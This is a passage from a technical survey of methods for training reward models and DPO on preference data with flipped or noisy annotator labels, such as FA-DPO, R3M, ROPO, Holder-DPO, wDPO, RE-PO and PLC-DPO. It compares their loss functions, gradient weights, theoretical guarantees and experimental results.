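Without anchors, letting the noise vary did not consistently improve accuracy. The normal model did worse than the vote-share Bradley–Terry model in three of the four comparisons at 1 billion parameters, but better in both comparisons at 8 billion. Skywork anchors raised accuracy over Bradley–Terry in every setting, by 0.4 to 22.3 points. On PPE-P, a second benchmark, the same anchors raised accuracy by at most 1.3 points in these settings, and lowered it by 3.0 points for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref.

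The anchors also gave the reward model information that the baselines lacked. The Skywork scorer alone reaches 93.1% on RewardBench, well above every trained model in the table, so the new reward model may have improved only because it learned from a better one. This cannot fully explain the DeepSeek-V4-Flash results, because two of the models trained with that judge's anchors beat its own score of 81.7%. But no baseline combined the anchors with a fixed standard deviation, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of variable noise from that of extra supervision.

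The researchers also used the reward models to choose among as many as 64 responses per prompt, with a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, supplying the reference scores. Models with anchors chose better responses than those without, and choosing by a low quantile of the predicted distribution worked better than choosing by a high one. At the 25th percentile, a response's score is its mean minus 0.67 standard deviations, so a wide spread lowers the score. The predicted spread therefore has some practical use, even if its source is unclear. In reinforcement learning, training with the normal model without anchors soon led to falling reference scores, while training with the anchored models remained stable.

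## Predicting the flip probability from features of the pair

Xu and colleagues built Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO) on their two-stage account of annotation. It predicts each pair's flip probability from features such as length. Like a noise scale, FA-DPO can make a label less informative, but it can also reverse the label, which a noise scale cannot do. When the predicted probability exceeds one half, FA-DPO trains the model towards the response that the label rejected.

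### Six features of a pair

After the annotator has formed a Bradley–Terry preference, something reverses the record with probability

ε = σ(ω₀ + ω · h)

Here h is a list of six features of the pair, and ω₀ and ω are learned weights. The features are the average over the two responses, and the absolute difference between them, of three quantities:

- Length, because long responses demand more of an annotator's attention.
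- Log-probability under the model in training. This stands in for perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is, because unusual text is harder to judge.
- The reward that DPO assigns to the response. A small difference means that the model barely distinguishes the two.

Swapping the two responses leaves all six features unchanged, so ε cannot depend on which response the annotator meant to choose. FA-DPO can therefore represent annotators who make more errors when the answers are long, but not annotators whose errors favour the longer answer, as in the earlier example of a length bonus.

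### The loss and its gradient weight

The loss is the mixture likelihood with a separate ε for each pair. With p again the model's probability for the recorded label, the gradient weight keeps the form it had for a constant ε:

(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

| Flip probability | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.094 |
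| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.073 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.073 | −0.30 | −0.21 |

At a flip probability of 0.5, the label carries no information, so the pair drops out of training. Xu and colleagues describe this as filtering out ambiguous, low-margin pairs. But a pair can have a flip probability of 0.5 even when one response is far better, if its recorded label is no more reliable than a coin toss.

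When the flip probability is above 0.5, the weight is negative, so training favours the rejected response. A flip probability of 0.8 has the same effect as reversing the label and assuming a flip probability of 0.2.

The researchers also argue that, when ε is below 0.5, the weight grows with p, the model's confidence in the label. The factor that multiplies DPO's weight does grow, but the resulting weight does not always. At ε = 0.2, it falls from 0.30 to 0.073 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

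### Warm-up and alternating updates

The derivative of the loss with respect to ε is

(2p − 1) / [(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The derivative of the loss with respect to ε is negative when p is below one half, so raising ε lowers the loss on labels that the language model contradicts. The flip model therefore learns which features tend to accompany those labels. When DPO training starts, every p is 0.5, so the derivative is zero and the flip model gets no training signal.

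For this reason FA-DPO begins with a warm-up of ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues rely on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. After the warm-up, for each batch, the method updates the flip model several times with the language model fixed, then the language model several times with the flip model fixed. Both updates use the same loss. The method adds little computation because training lasts one epoch and DPO already computes the quantities used to calculate the features.

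In a test with 20% injected flips, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77.0% to 98.4% and the win rate from 53.2% to 82.9%. These results are for cycles with 20 batches for the flip model and 50 for the language model.

The initial training with ordinary DPO also has to end before the language model learns the pattern of errors in the labels. The flip model can find flips only while the language model has learned the general preference but not yet that pattern. With unlimited labels, ordinary DPO learns the proportion of recorded labels that favour each response, including the flipped ones. If 77% of the recorded labels favour a response and the model has learned p = 0.77, a flip probability of 0 fits the labels perfectly, so the flip model has no reason to predict any flips.

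### Two guarantees that depend on each other

Xu and colleagues prove two results. The first is consistency, meaning that with unlimited data, the language model that minimises the FA-DPO loss on flipped labels also minimises the DPO loss on clean ones. Luo and colleagues point out that this holds only if the flip model is correct. The proof also excludes flip probabilities of exactly one half, and it minimises over all possible margins, not just those a particular network can produce.

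Errors in ε can greatly change the learned preference. In the earlier example, 20% flips turn a 95% preference into a 77% share of recorded labels. If the flip model predicts 5%, the language model learns a preference of 80%. If it predicts 30%, no preference below 100% fits, and the margin grows without limit. If it predicts 80%, the language model learns a preference of only 5%.

The second result is that, under gradient descent, the squared distance between the flip model's weights and their correct values shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The proof assumes that the language model already gives the true preference probability for every pair, that the weights start near their correct values, and that every p is at least a fixed distance from one half. The last assumption is needed because at p = 0.5 a flip does not change the distribution of labels, so it cannot be detected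 from them.

The first result therefore requires a correct flip model, and the second requires a correct language model. Alternating training starts with neither, and no theorem covers learning both models together.

### Why one label cannot separate preference from flip

Learning the two models jointly is even harder because their errors can cancel out. The same share of labels can come from a strong preference with flips or a weaker one without flips. For this reason, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, call instance-dependent noise unidentifiable from noisy data without further assumptions.

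FA-DPO's logistic formula restricts the possible patterns of flips, but it always allows flip probabilities close to zero for every pair. A language model flexible enough to match the recorded shares can therefore fit the whole dataset as if almost no labels were flipped. Ruling this out requires some restriction on the preferences themselves. Chains of comparisons can provide one, as in the earlier example of responses A, B and C, but a dataset with a single pair per prompt has no such chains.

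Xia and colleagues use anchor points, items that almost certainly belong to a known class. The equivalent for preferences would be a fluent answer paired with gibberish. If everyone would prefer the fluent answer, the share of labels favoring the gibberish equals that pair's flip probability. Applying this to other pairs requires assuming that the same flip formula holds for them, and obvious pairs may be a poor guide to how annotators behave on hard ones. Other researchers have assumed symmetric flips or an upper limit on the flip rate, but Xia and colleagues note that these assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

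Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023) prove in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* that three independent, informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify its flip rates, up to an exchange of the two classes. This is consistent with the earlier point that even a thousand labels on one pair cannot separate preference from flip, because in their setting all three annotators try to report the same hidden answer. Two such annotators would always agree without flips, but they agree 68% of the time if flips are symmetric with probability 0.2.

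Under FA-DPO's model, each annotator first forms their own preference. If 77% of recorded labels favour one response, two annotators agree 65% of the time whether or not any labels are flipped. Three labels per pair would therefore help when the pair has one right answer, such as the correct solution to an equation, but not when preferences vary, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Labels on similar items can sometimes replace repeated labels on the same item. Liu and colleagues show that an item's two nearest neighbours can supply the missing labels if all three items share the same true label and flip rates. They cite a finding that over 99% of items had neighbours with the same true label when the features came from a network trained on clean labels, and roughly 80% or more did with weaker features. Those figures come from classification, and two pairs of long chat responses may look alike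 without having the same winner.

As with logistic regression, reversing every preference in FA-DPO and replacing every ε with 1 − ε fits the labels equally well. This only requires changing the signs of ω₀ and ω. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes the same problem for models that give each annotator a positive or negative trust score, and warns that the two solutions train towards opposite rewards. Capping ε at one half would remove the ambiguity, but FA-DPO could then no longer reverse labels. In practice, the warm-up has to select the right solution by starting from a model that gives most labels a low flip probability.

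Even perfect knowledge of the preferences would not reveal every flip. Luo and colleagues consider a pair with a known reward gap d whose single label is equally likely to be flipped or intact. Any method for deciding whether the label was flipped will be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is also the annotator's chance of preferring the worse response. Finding every flip in a dataset of n pairs requires gaps on the order of log n, or about 10 for 20,000 pairs. A feature-based method can achieve a lower error rate on a particular label only if the features make a flip more or less likely than not before the label is seen.

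### Results with injected flips

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a dataset whose preferred and rejected responses come from clearly different distributions. They first removed UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. This filtering gives cleaner labels to flip and removes the near-ties that the convergence proof has to exclude.

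They then injected flips with a logistic noise model using the same family of features and tested the trained models on unflipped pairs. The baselines were DPO, SimPO, cDPO, rDPO and ROPO, which gives suspect pairs less weight. Win rates are against the model before preference training, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge for Pythia-1B and GPT-4o for the larger models. The table gives percentages, and the best baseline may differ between columns.

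| Model, dataset and injected flips | Accuracy: DPO | Accuracy: best baseline | Accuracy: FA-DPO | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: best baseline | Win rate: FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback, 10% | 61.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 67.8 | 68.5 |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 | 56.4 | 66.1 | 66.9 |
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9 | 54.1 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 69.8 |
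| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden, 20% | 83.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 | 30.0 | 62.3 | 82.9 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden, 40% | 58.6 | 62.0 | 98.8 | 26.9 | 54.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, 20% | 73.9 | 75.8 | 78.8 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback, 40% | 65.0 | 66.6 | 78.9 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback, 20% | 71.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 45.8 | 54.8 | 61.4 |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback, 40% | 62.1 | 64.4 | 78.5 | 35.4 | 45.0 | 59.0 |

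FA-DPO's accuracy hardly changes as flips increase, while the accuracy of every baseline falls sharply. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, FA-DPO beats the best baseline by nearly 17 points in accuracy but by only about 2.5 points in win rate. Each win rate comes from 1,000 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the smaller win-rate leads at 10% and 20% flips could easily be due to chance.

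In that setting, win rate is also a poor measure of damage from flips. DPO's win rate was higher with 40% flips than with 20%, even though its accuracy fell close to 50%. The published judging prompt may contribute to this, because it gives harmlessness the highest priority, while UltraFeedback's scores also reward following instructions and being helpful. The results for the two larger models with 40% flips, and for HH_Golden, are more convincing, with win-rate leads of 12 to 25 points.

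### Flips that follow a rule

The way the researchers placed the flips explains much of this gap. They tuned the noise model so that the desired share of pairs had a flip probability of at least 0.8, then flipped all of those pairs and no others. The features therefore fully determine which labels are flipped, and a flat boundary in feature space separates the reversed labels from the intact ones.

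A language model can learn such a rule as if it were a preference. Without injected flips, DPO's accuracy on HH_Golden was 98.9%. If a model kept that accuracy on the kinds of pair whose labels weren't flipped, learned the reversed preference equally well on the others, and was tested on the same mix of pairs, it would score 89%, 79%, 70% and 60% at flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. DPO scored 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%. The baselines seem to have learned most of the flip rule, although the two larger models were less affected by it on UltraFeedback.

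cDPO and rDPO can do little under these conditions because they rely on most labels being right for every kind of pair, and every label on the flipped side is wrong. FA-DPO can predict a flip probability above one half for those pairs and reverse their labels. The experiment shows that FA-DPO can undo a systematic reversal that depends on simple features. Human errors are unlikely to take this form. If annotators mislabelled 10% of short pairs and 30% of long ones, most labels would be right for both kinds, and FA-DPO's ability to reverse labels would not help.

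The researchers could have run a milder test by drawing each flip at random with the probability from their noise model. In their image-classification experiments, Xia and colleagues draw a separate flip rate for each item, use its features to decide which wrong classes are likely, and then draw the label at random. Their method doesn't transfer directly to preferences because, with only two classes, there is one wrong label and the features would have no effect on the noise.

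Xu and colleagues tried to make the test harder for their own method. Their noise model could use all the features, but they gave the fitted flip model only the length features, to imitate the mismatch between an estimated flip model and real errors. This mismatch may be small, because their "perplexity" features use the log-probability of the whole response without dividing by the number of tokens. Longer responses therefore tend to have lower values, so length carries much of the information withheld from the flip model. In the plots, the learned flip model's predictions closely track the true flip probabilities and clearly separate flipped pairs from intact ones, which fits this explanation.

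The comparison also lacks the fair control described earlier, the mixture likelihood with a constant ε. That control might do badly on these data, since it too assumes that most labels are right, but it gives little weight to labels to which a warmed-up model assigns very low probability. The list of hyperparameters gives no ε for cDPO or rDPO, so it is unclear how carefully the researchers tuned those baselines.

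Luo and colleagues included the constant-rate mixture in a simulation where flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. They fitted linear models, tuned every method on clean validation data and averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%. The relative error in the learned weights was 0.666 for DPO, 0.556 for rDPO, 0.530 for the constant-rate mixture and 0.526 for their own method, which did best. The constant-rate mixture therefore achieved about 97% of the best method's improvement over DPO, even though it assumes a single flip rate and the flips were instance-dependent. They did not test FA-DPO, and a linear model is much simpler than a language model.

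## Down-weighting or discarding pairs that the model contradicts

FA-DPO requires knowing which features make errors likely. Other methods use the model being trained to detect wrong labels. If the model strongly prefers the response labeled as rejected, these methods treat the label as possibly wrong and reduce its influence. Like FA-DPO's warm-up, this works only if the model learns the general pattern of preferences before it fits the wrong labels.

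The simplest version discards suspect pairs. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses trimmed maximum likelihood, which assumes that a share ε of the labels is corrupt and jointly selects the reward model and the 1 − ε share of pairs that give the highest likelihood. The developer has to supply ε, and each pair gets either full weight or none.

### Four losses and their gradient weights

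R3M, which Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adds a shift δ to each pair's margin m and charges for it:

−log σ(m + δ) + λ|δ|

A positive shift accounts for a label that the model contradicts, and the penalty λ, between 0 and 1, keeps most shifts at zero. For a fixed model the best shift is

δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − m, 0}

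Substituting this into the loss gives a gradient weight of min(1 − p, λ), where p = σ(m) is the model's probability for the label. R3M is therefore DPO with the gradient weight capped at λ.

ROPO combines a new loss with filtering. Its loss is

[4α/(1 + α)²] × [−log σ(m) + α σ(−m)]

The first term in the second bracket is the DPO loss. The second term cannot exceed α, so it stops growing when the model strongly contradicts a label. The main experiments use α = 14, which makes the gradient weight peak near a margin of −0.1 and fall towards 0.25 as the contradiction grows. Between rounds of training, ROPO also drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss.

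Hölder-DPO goes further and lets the weight fall to zero. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, replaced the divergence that DPO minimises with one that is less sensitive to outliers. The loss for one pair is

−(1 + γ)p^γ + γp^(1+γ)

and its gradient weight is γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)². They set γ to 2. Statisticians call a loss "redescending" when the influence of an outlier shrinks to nothing as the outlier becomes more extreme.

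wDPO, from Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *wDPO*, makes two adjustments within each training batch:

1. After the first 30% of training, it measures how much reversing each label would lower the loss, which works out to −m. It gives the most contradicted pairs a correction weight w and trains on (1 − w) times the loss for the label plus w times the loss for its reverse. The average w in a batch cannot exceed a budget of 0.15 (elsewhere the paper gives 0.3).
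2. It finds the 70th percentile of the batch's losses and pulls higher losses towards it, which multiplies their gradients by a factor between 0 and 1.

The first adjustment subtracts w from DPO's gradient weight, so a large enough w reverses the label.

The table gives the gradient weights, with the constant-rate mixture likelihood for comparison. The losses have different scales, so the pattern within a column matters more than differences between columns. The ROPO weights are those before filtering, and the wDPO weights are those after warm-up for a batch containing only these five pairs.

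| Model margin | DPO | Mixture, ε = 0.2 | R3M, λ = 0.5 | ROPO, α = 14 | Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | wDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

wDPO ignores the pair at −1 but not the one at −4. Its first adjustment has already lowered the loss at −4, so the pair at −1 now has the highest loss and the second adjustment removes its gradient.

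The mixture likelihood is redescending, meaning that the weight it gives a pair falls to zero as the margin becomes more negative, and it needs only one flip rate for the whole dataset. Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier alignment method is redescending, but they checked DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO (a distributionally robust loss), not the mixture likelihood.

### Tolerating flips at the cost of preference strength

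ROPO's second term and the Hölder-DPO loss at γ = 2 have a useful property in common. The loss for a label and the loss for its reverse add up to a constant, c. If L is the loss for one response winning and a share q of labels favours that response, the average loss is

qL + (1 − q)(c − L) = (1 − q)c + (2q − 1)L

Flips with probability ε multiply the factor 2q − 1 by 1 − 2ε. If ε is the same for every pair, this rescales the part of the loss that depends on the model without moving its minimum. The developer doesn't need to know ε, and the result holds even when pairs share parameters. If ε varies, pairs with more frequent flips lose more influence. With 5% flips on easy pairs and 35% on hard ones, the factors are 0.9 and 0.3, so a hard pair counts a third as much as an easy one, but both still move the model in the right direction.

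However, models trained with these losses learn which response most labels favour, not how strongly annotators prefer it. Whenever q is above one half, the loss approaches its minimum as the margin grows without limit. The next table shows the preference each method learns with unlimited labels, if the model can fit each pair separately. In the first case, 60% of annotators prefer the response and no labels are flipped. In the second, 95% prefer it and 20% of labels are flipped, so 77% of recorded labels favour it.

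| Method | True 60%, no flips | True 95%, 20% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60% | 77% |
| Mixture, ε = 0.2 | 67% | 95% |
| R3M, λ = 0.5 | 67% | 85% |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 88% | 97% |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 100% | 100% |

ROPO and Hölder-DPO thus turn a genuine near-tie into a strong preference. *ROPO* presents the DPO term as a way to keep preferences softer and avoid discrimination against minorities, but the term has little effect at α = 14.

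### What the guarantees cover

For R3M, Bukharin and colleagues prove that with n pairs, of which s are corrupt, the squared error in the learned rewards is at most of order

(s + number of prompt–response combinations) / n

This bound shrinks to zero only if the share of corrupt pairs also shrinks to zero. Luo and colleagues object that the share of wrong labels in real preference data stays the same as the dataset grows.

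The theorem also sets the penalty so high that R3M reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry training with bounded rewards. The penalty corresponds to λ = 1 in the loss above, where each unit of shift adds 1 to the penalty and always lowers the rest of the loss by less than 1, so every shift is zero. The theorem therefore shows that a few bad labels do little harm to the standard method, but not that a positive shift helps.

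ROPO's alternation between training and filtering is guaranteed to converge, because neither step raises the total loss. Convergence does not ensure that the discarded pairs are the flipped ones. The researchers argue that their loss separates flipped from correct labels better than DPO's. For a given model, though, both losses fall as the margin rises, so they rank the pairs identically. Any advantage must come from ROPO's loss producing a different model. That advantage can be large. In one test on summaries of Reddit posts, injected flips made up about 60% of the 20% of pairs with the highest loss under ROPO, compared with about 34% under DPO.

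Hölder-DPO assumes that the correct model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. Near-ties violate this assumption, since even a correct model gives both labels a probability near one half. The assumption also supports an estimate of the flip rate, which simplifies to

1 − [mean of p × mean of p^γ] / [mean of p^(1+γ)]

If a model gives 80% of labels a probability of 1 and the rest a probability of 0, the formula correctly estimates 20% contamination. But it also counts ordinary disagreement as contamination, so at γ = 2 it gives 14% even when every pair has a reward gap of 1, no label is flipped and the model is exactly right.

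Estimates of contamination in the same dataset can therefore differ widely. For HH-RLHF, Fujisawa and colleagues estimate about 25%, while R3M assigns a nonzero shift to only 1.2% of pairs.

wDPO has no comparable theorem, and its correction is not always sparse. The formula that distributes the correction concentrates it on a few pairs when some margins are strongly negative. If the negative margins in a batch add up to less than 1, however, it gives every pair some correction, including pairs where the model agrees with the label.

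### Tests with injected flips

The R3M and ROPO experiments date from 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. Bukharin and colleagues had simulated annotators compare robot movements and measured performance as a share of what a robot achieves when trained on the true reward. In their harshest test, they reversed the quarter of labels with the largest reward gaps. R3M scored 0.21, 0.26 and 0.16 on three tasks, and ordinary training scored 0.09, 0.21 and 0.08, so both mostly failed. R3M did better when annotators chose according to the Bradley–Terry model with a large noise scale. At a scale of 2, it raised the score for controlling a simulated four-legged robot from 0.67 to 0.85. That dataset contained no flips in the sense used here, so the gain cannot come from finding them.

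They also trained Llama 2 7B on dialogue and summarisation data with randomly flipped labels. R3M beat DPO at every flip rate they plotted, and its lead was larger on summarisation.

The ROPO researchers flipped labels at random in three datasets. The table gives win rates for Mistral 7B on two of them, with GPT-4 as judge. For UltraFeedback, the model's responses were compared with those of an older OpenAI model. For TL;DR, the Reddit dataset, they were compared with the dataset's preferred summaries.

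| Training data | Injected flips | DPO | rDPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | None | 90.6% | 87.0% | 91.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 86.2% | 84.5% | 88.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 82.7% | 83.2% | 87.7% |
| TL;DR | None | 63.0% | 62.4% | 79.0% |
| TL;DR | 20% | 56.8% | 54.4% | 77.8% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 49.6% | 52.6% | 75.8% |

*ROPO* calls filtering its most effective component, but in its UltraFeedback ablation with 40% flips, changing the loss helped more. The new loss raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and filtering added another 1.7 points. Without injected flips, the new loss and filtering together scored 89.4%, below DPO's 90.6%. ROPO overtook DPO only when it also generated new responses for the discarded prompts. *ROPO* reports no such ablation for TL;DR, where ROPO's lead was already 16 points without injected flips.

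Hölder-DPO's main test repeats the film-review experiment that Chowdhury and colleagues used for rDPO. With 40% of labels flipped at random, Hölder-DPO had a mean reward of 0.94 at γ = 2 and 0.96 at γ = 6, and it estimated the flip rate at 24% and 41% respectively. At γ = 2, about 93% of the labels it marked as flipped had been flipped. On conversations from the OASST1 dataset, also with 40% flips, an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model won 63.1% of comparisons when trained with Hölder-DPO, 60.6% with Dr. DPO, 58.0% with DPO and 57.4% with rDPO. The methods ranked in the same order on a 12-billion-parameter model. All these flips were uniform, which suits Hölder-DPO because its loss doesn't need an estimate of a uniform flip rate.

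Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and also flipped labels at random. Their win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4.1 mini judged the model's answer safer than the dataset's preferred answer. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts on which a separate safety model judged the answer unsafe.

| Measure | Injected flips | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | wDPO |
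|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | None | 44.2% | 46.5% | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Win rate | 30% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 52.9% | 55.1% |
| Attack success | None | 57.1% | 57.8% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Attack success | 30% | 69.1% | 65.7% | 32.0% | 22.1% |

The researchers conclude that wDPO degrades more gracefully than the alternatives. The attack success rates support this against Dr. DPO, where wDPO's lead grows from 4 to 10 points. The win rates don't, since the lead is 2.5 points without flips and 2.2 points with 30% flips. Most of the improvement over DPO is present without added flips.

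Methods often do worse in papers that propose a competing method. In the paper that introduced it, rDPO reached a mean reward of 0.99 on film reviews with 40% flips. Fujisawa and colleagues found that rDPO did worse than Hölder-DPO in a very similar test, but their best result was only 0.96. Among the language-model win rates given above, rDPO's lead over DPO at the highest flip rate ranges from −0.6 to 3.0 points, although the ROPO researchers also measured a lead of 10.8 points with Llama 2 7B on TL;DR.

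In a competitor's test, ROPO was also among the baselines that were far less accurate than FA-DPO when many labels were flipped according to a rule. ROPO can reduce a label's influence or drop the pair, but it cannot train towards the opposite label.

None of the four papers compares its method with the constant-rate mixture likelihood, so their experiments do not show whether a new loss is needed to limit the influence of strongly contradicted labels.

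### Rare but correct preferences

A model may contradict a correct label because it has not yet learned an exception. Suppose annotators usually prefer detailed answers but want two short sentences when someone describes a medical emergency. If emergencies are rare, the model first learns to favour detail and then contradicts the labels on those prompts. At a margin of −4, DPO gives such a label about twice the weight it gives a pair on which the model is undecided. R3M gives the two equal weight, and ROPO gives the contradicted label about a third of the undecided pair's weight. Hölder-DPO gives it about one two-hundredth, so the model may never learn the exception.

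*ROPO* acknowledges that filtering can remove important prompts, such as one written to reduce occupational discrimination. To restore them, it has the model write new responses to each discarded prompt. It then pairs each of the two original responses with each new one, labels the original as better, and keeps the pair with the lowest loss. This restores the prompt but not the comparison between the original responses. If the discarded label correctly ranked a fair answer above a biased one, the replacement pair could teach the model to prefer the biased answer to its own new response.

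Bukharin and colleagues discuss a related case, in which the true reward changes abruptly for some kinds of input. They say that R3M can treat these pairs as outliers and learn better on other inputs, but concede that it does not improve learning on the outliers. That may be reasonable when the unusual pairs are unimportant, but safety-critical cases are often unusual.

Liu and colleagues try to limit the damage by keeping every pair in the dataset and limiting the total correction in each batch. They found that setting this limit high hurt performance, which they attribute to corrections on pairs that were difficult but correctly labelled. They report that an aggressive cap on high losses also suppresses useful gradients from informative hard pairs.

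Fujisawa and colleagues inspected some of the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged in HH-RLHF. In many, both responses gave information in answer to a harmful request, which they argue led annotators to rank such pairs inconsistently. But a label can be correct even when confidence in it is low, and a developer may want the model to learn which of two harmful answers is less dangerous. A direct test would add a small group of correct but unusual preferences to a dataset and measure how many each method learns, whereas the main experiments in these papers only add errors.

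### Weights for parts of a response

All these methods give one weight to a whole pair, although a bad response can contain good passages. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a response that names Sydney as the capital of Australia and its largest city. Only the first claim is wrong, but sequence-level methods give every word the same weight.

PORT weights individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Zhu and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far flipped labels can distort the training gradient. The weight that minimises this bound is proportional to

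exp(−λ × flip probability × size of the token's gradient)

where λ controls how strongly the weights vary. Flip probabilities are unknown and token gradients are expensive to compute, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability that the model gives them, compares the ranks of the preferred and rejected responses at each position, and sets the weight from the difference.

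The substitute is much cruder than the formula, because the tenth token of one response need not correspond to the tenth token of the other, and a common word can rank highly wherever it appears. The researchers report consistent gains over whole-response methods on HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for instruction following. But their noise models flip the label of a whole pair, so these tests do not show whether PORT can identify which words are wrong.

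## Reversing labels that the model contradicts

R3M, ROPO and Hölder-DPO only reduce a suspect pair's influence. Reversing the label recovers the information in a mislabeled pair, but it is riskier, because it reduces the number of wrong labels only if more than half of the labels it reverses were wrong.

FA-DPO uses features such as length to decide which labels to reverse. Like wDPO, the three methods below rely on the model margin alone.

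### RE-PO learns the flip rate during training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, give each annotator a reliability η, the probability that a label from that annotator is not a flip. Training alternates between two steps, an approach called expectation-maximisation:

1. Use the current model and η to calculate the probability w that each label is correct. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label, w = ηp / [ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)].
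2. Train on w times the DPO loss for the label plus (1 − w) times the loss for its reverse, and move η towards the average w in the batch.

In RE-PO, the gradient weight is w − p, as in the constant-rate mixture likelihood. Whenever η is above one half, w exceeds p, so a low w weakens the label's influence without reversing its direction. Cao and colleagues instead explain that a low w turns training towards the opposite response. With a single η, RE-PO differs from the constant-rate likelihood only in learning the flip rate instead of requiring the developer to set it. Experiments that include RE-PO therefore come close to having the control that most of this literature lacks.

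The researchers prove that η converges to its true value if the language model already gives the true preference probabilities. When they flipped labels in the training data of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the estimates closely tracked the true reliability. The benchmark gains are less certain because they depend on η's starting value. On data without added flips, Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.5% with DPO and 35.5% with RE-PO when η started at 0.9. With starting values of 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99, RE-PO reached only about 31%.

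### PLC-DPO sorts pairs into three states

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, add a third possibility: a label may be clean, flipped or tied, where "tied" means that the pair gives no useful direction. Their default version processes each training batch as follows:

1. Standardize each model margin m by computing z = (m − μ)/s, where μ and s are running estimates of the margins' mean and standard deviation.
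2. Score the three states. The clean score is proportional to exp(z/0.55), the flipped score to exp(−z/0.55) and the tied score to exp(−|z|/1.15). Each also has a fixed starting weight. Dividing by their sum turns the scores into shares q.
3. Average three losses using these shares: −log σ(m) for clean, −log σ(−m) for flipped and log(1 + e^|m|) for tied. The tied loss is lowest at a margin of zero.
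4. Mix this average with the DPO loss, giving the average a weight g and the DPO loss a weight 1 − g.

The mixing weight g depends on how decisively one state wins:

g = γ × [(largest share − 1/3) / (2/3)]^0.8

During the first 7% of training, γ is 0 and the method is ordinary DPO. After that, γ rises to as much as 0.85. Training treats the shares as constants, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing how it sorts a pair.

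These steps reduce to a familiar formula. The gradient weight is

- 1 − p − g × q(flipped) when the model contradicts the label, and
- 1 − p − g × [q(flipped) + q(tied)] when the model agrees with it.

This is cDPO's gradient weight, 1 − p − ε, with a different smoothing rate ε for each pair. The rate can exceed one half, unlike cDPO's usual rates, and training can then push the model away from the recorded label.

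Because the first step subtracts the mean, z can be negative even when the model agrees with the label, if it agrees less strongly than average. Cho and colleagues nevertheless interpret a large negative z as the model contradicting the label. Suppose the average margin is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.2 and a pair has a margin of 0.1, so z is −1. If the three starting weights are equal, the flipped share is 0.91 and g can reach 0.76. The smoothing rate is then 0.74 and the gradient weight is 0.475 − 0.74, or about −0.27, so PLC-DPO would push against a label that the model agrees with. The researchers omit the actual starting weights from their table of settings, so the exact point at which this happens may differ.

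### RW-DPO starts by trusting every label

RW-DPO, which Luo and colleagues published in October 2026, gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and uses the mixture likelihood with a flip probability of 1 − w. A weight of 1 gives the DPO loss, a weight of 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses the label.

Without a further restriction, the best weight w would be 1 whenever the model's preference matches the label and 0 whenever it doesn't, so training would only reinforce what the model had already learned. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty for lowering w. The penalty is zero at w = 1 and rises as w falls until w reaches a "saturation weight", below which it stays constant, so the method can reverse a label with a finite penalty.

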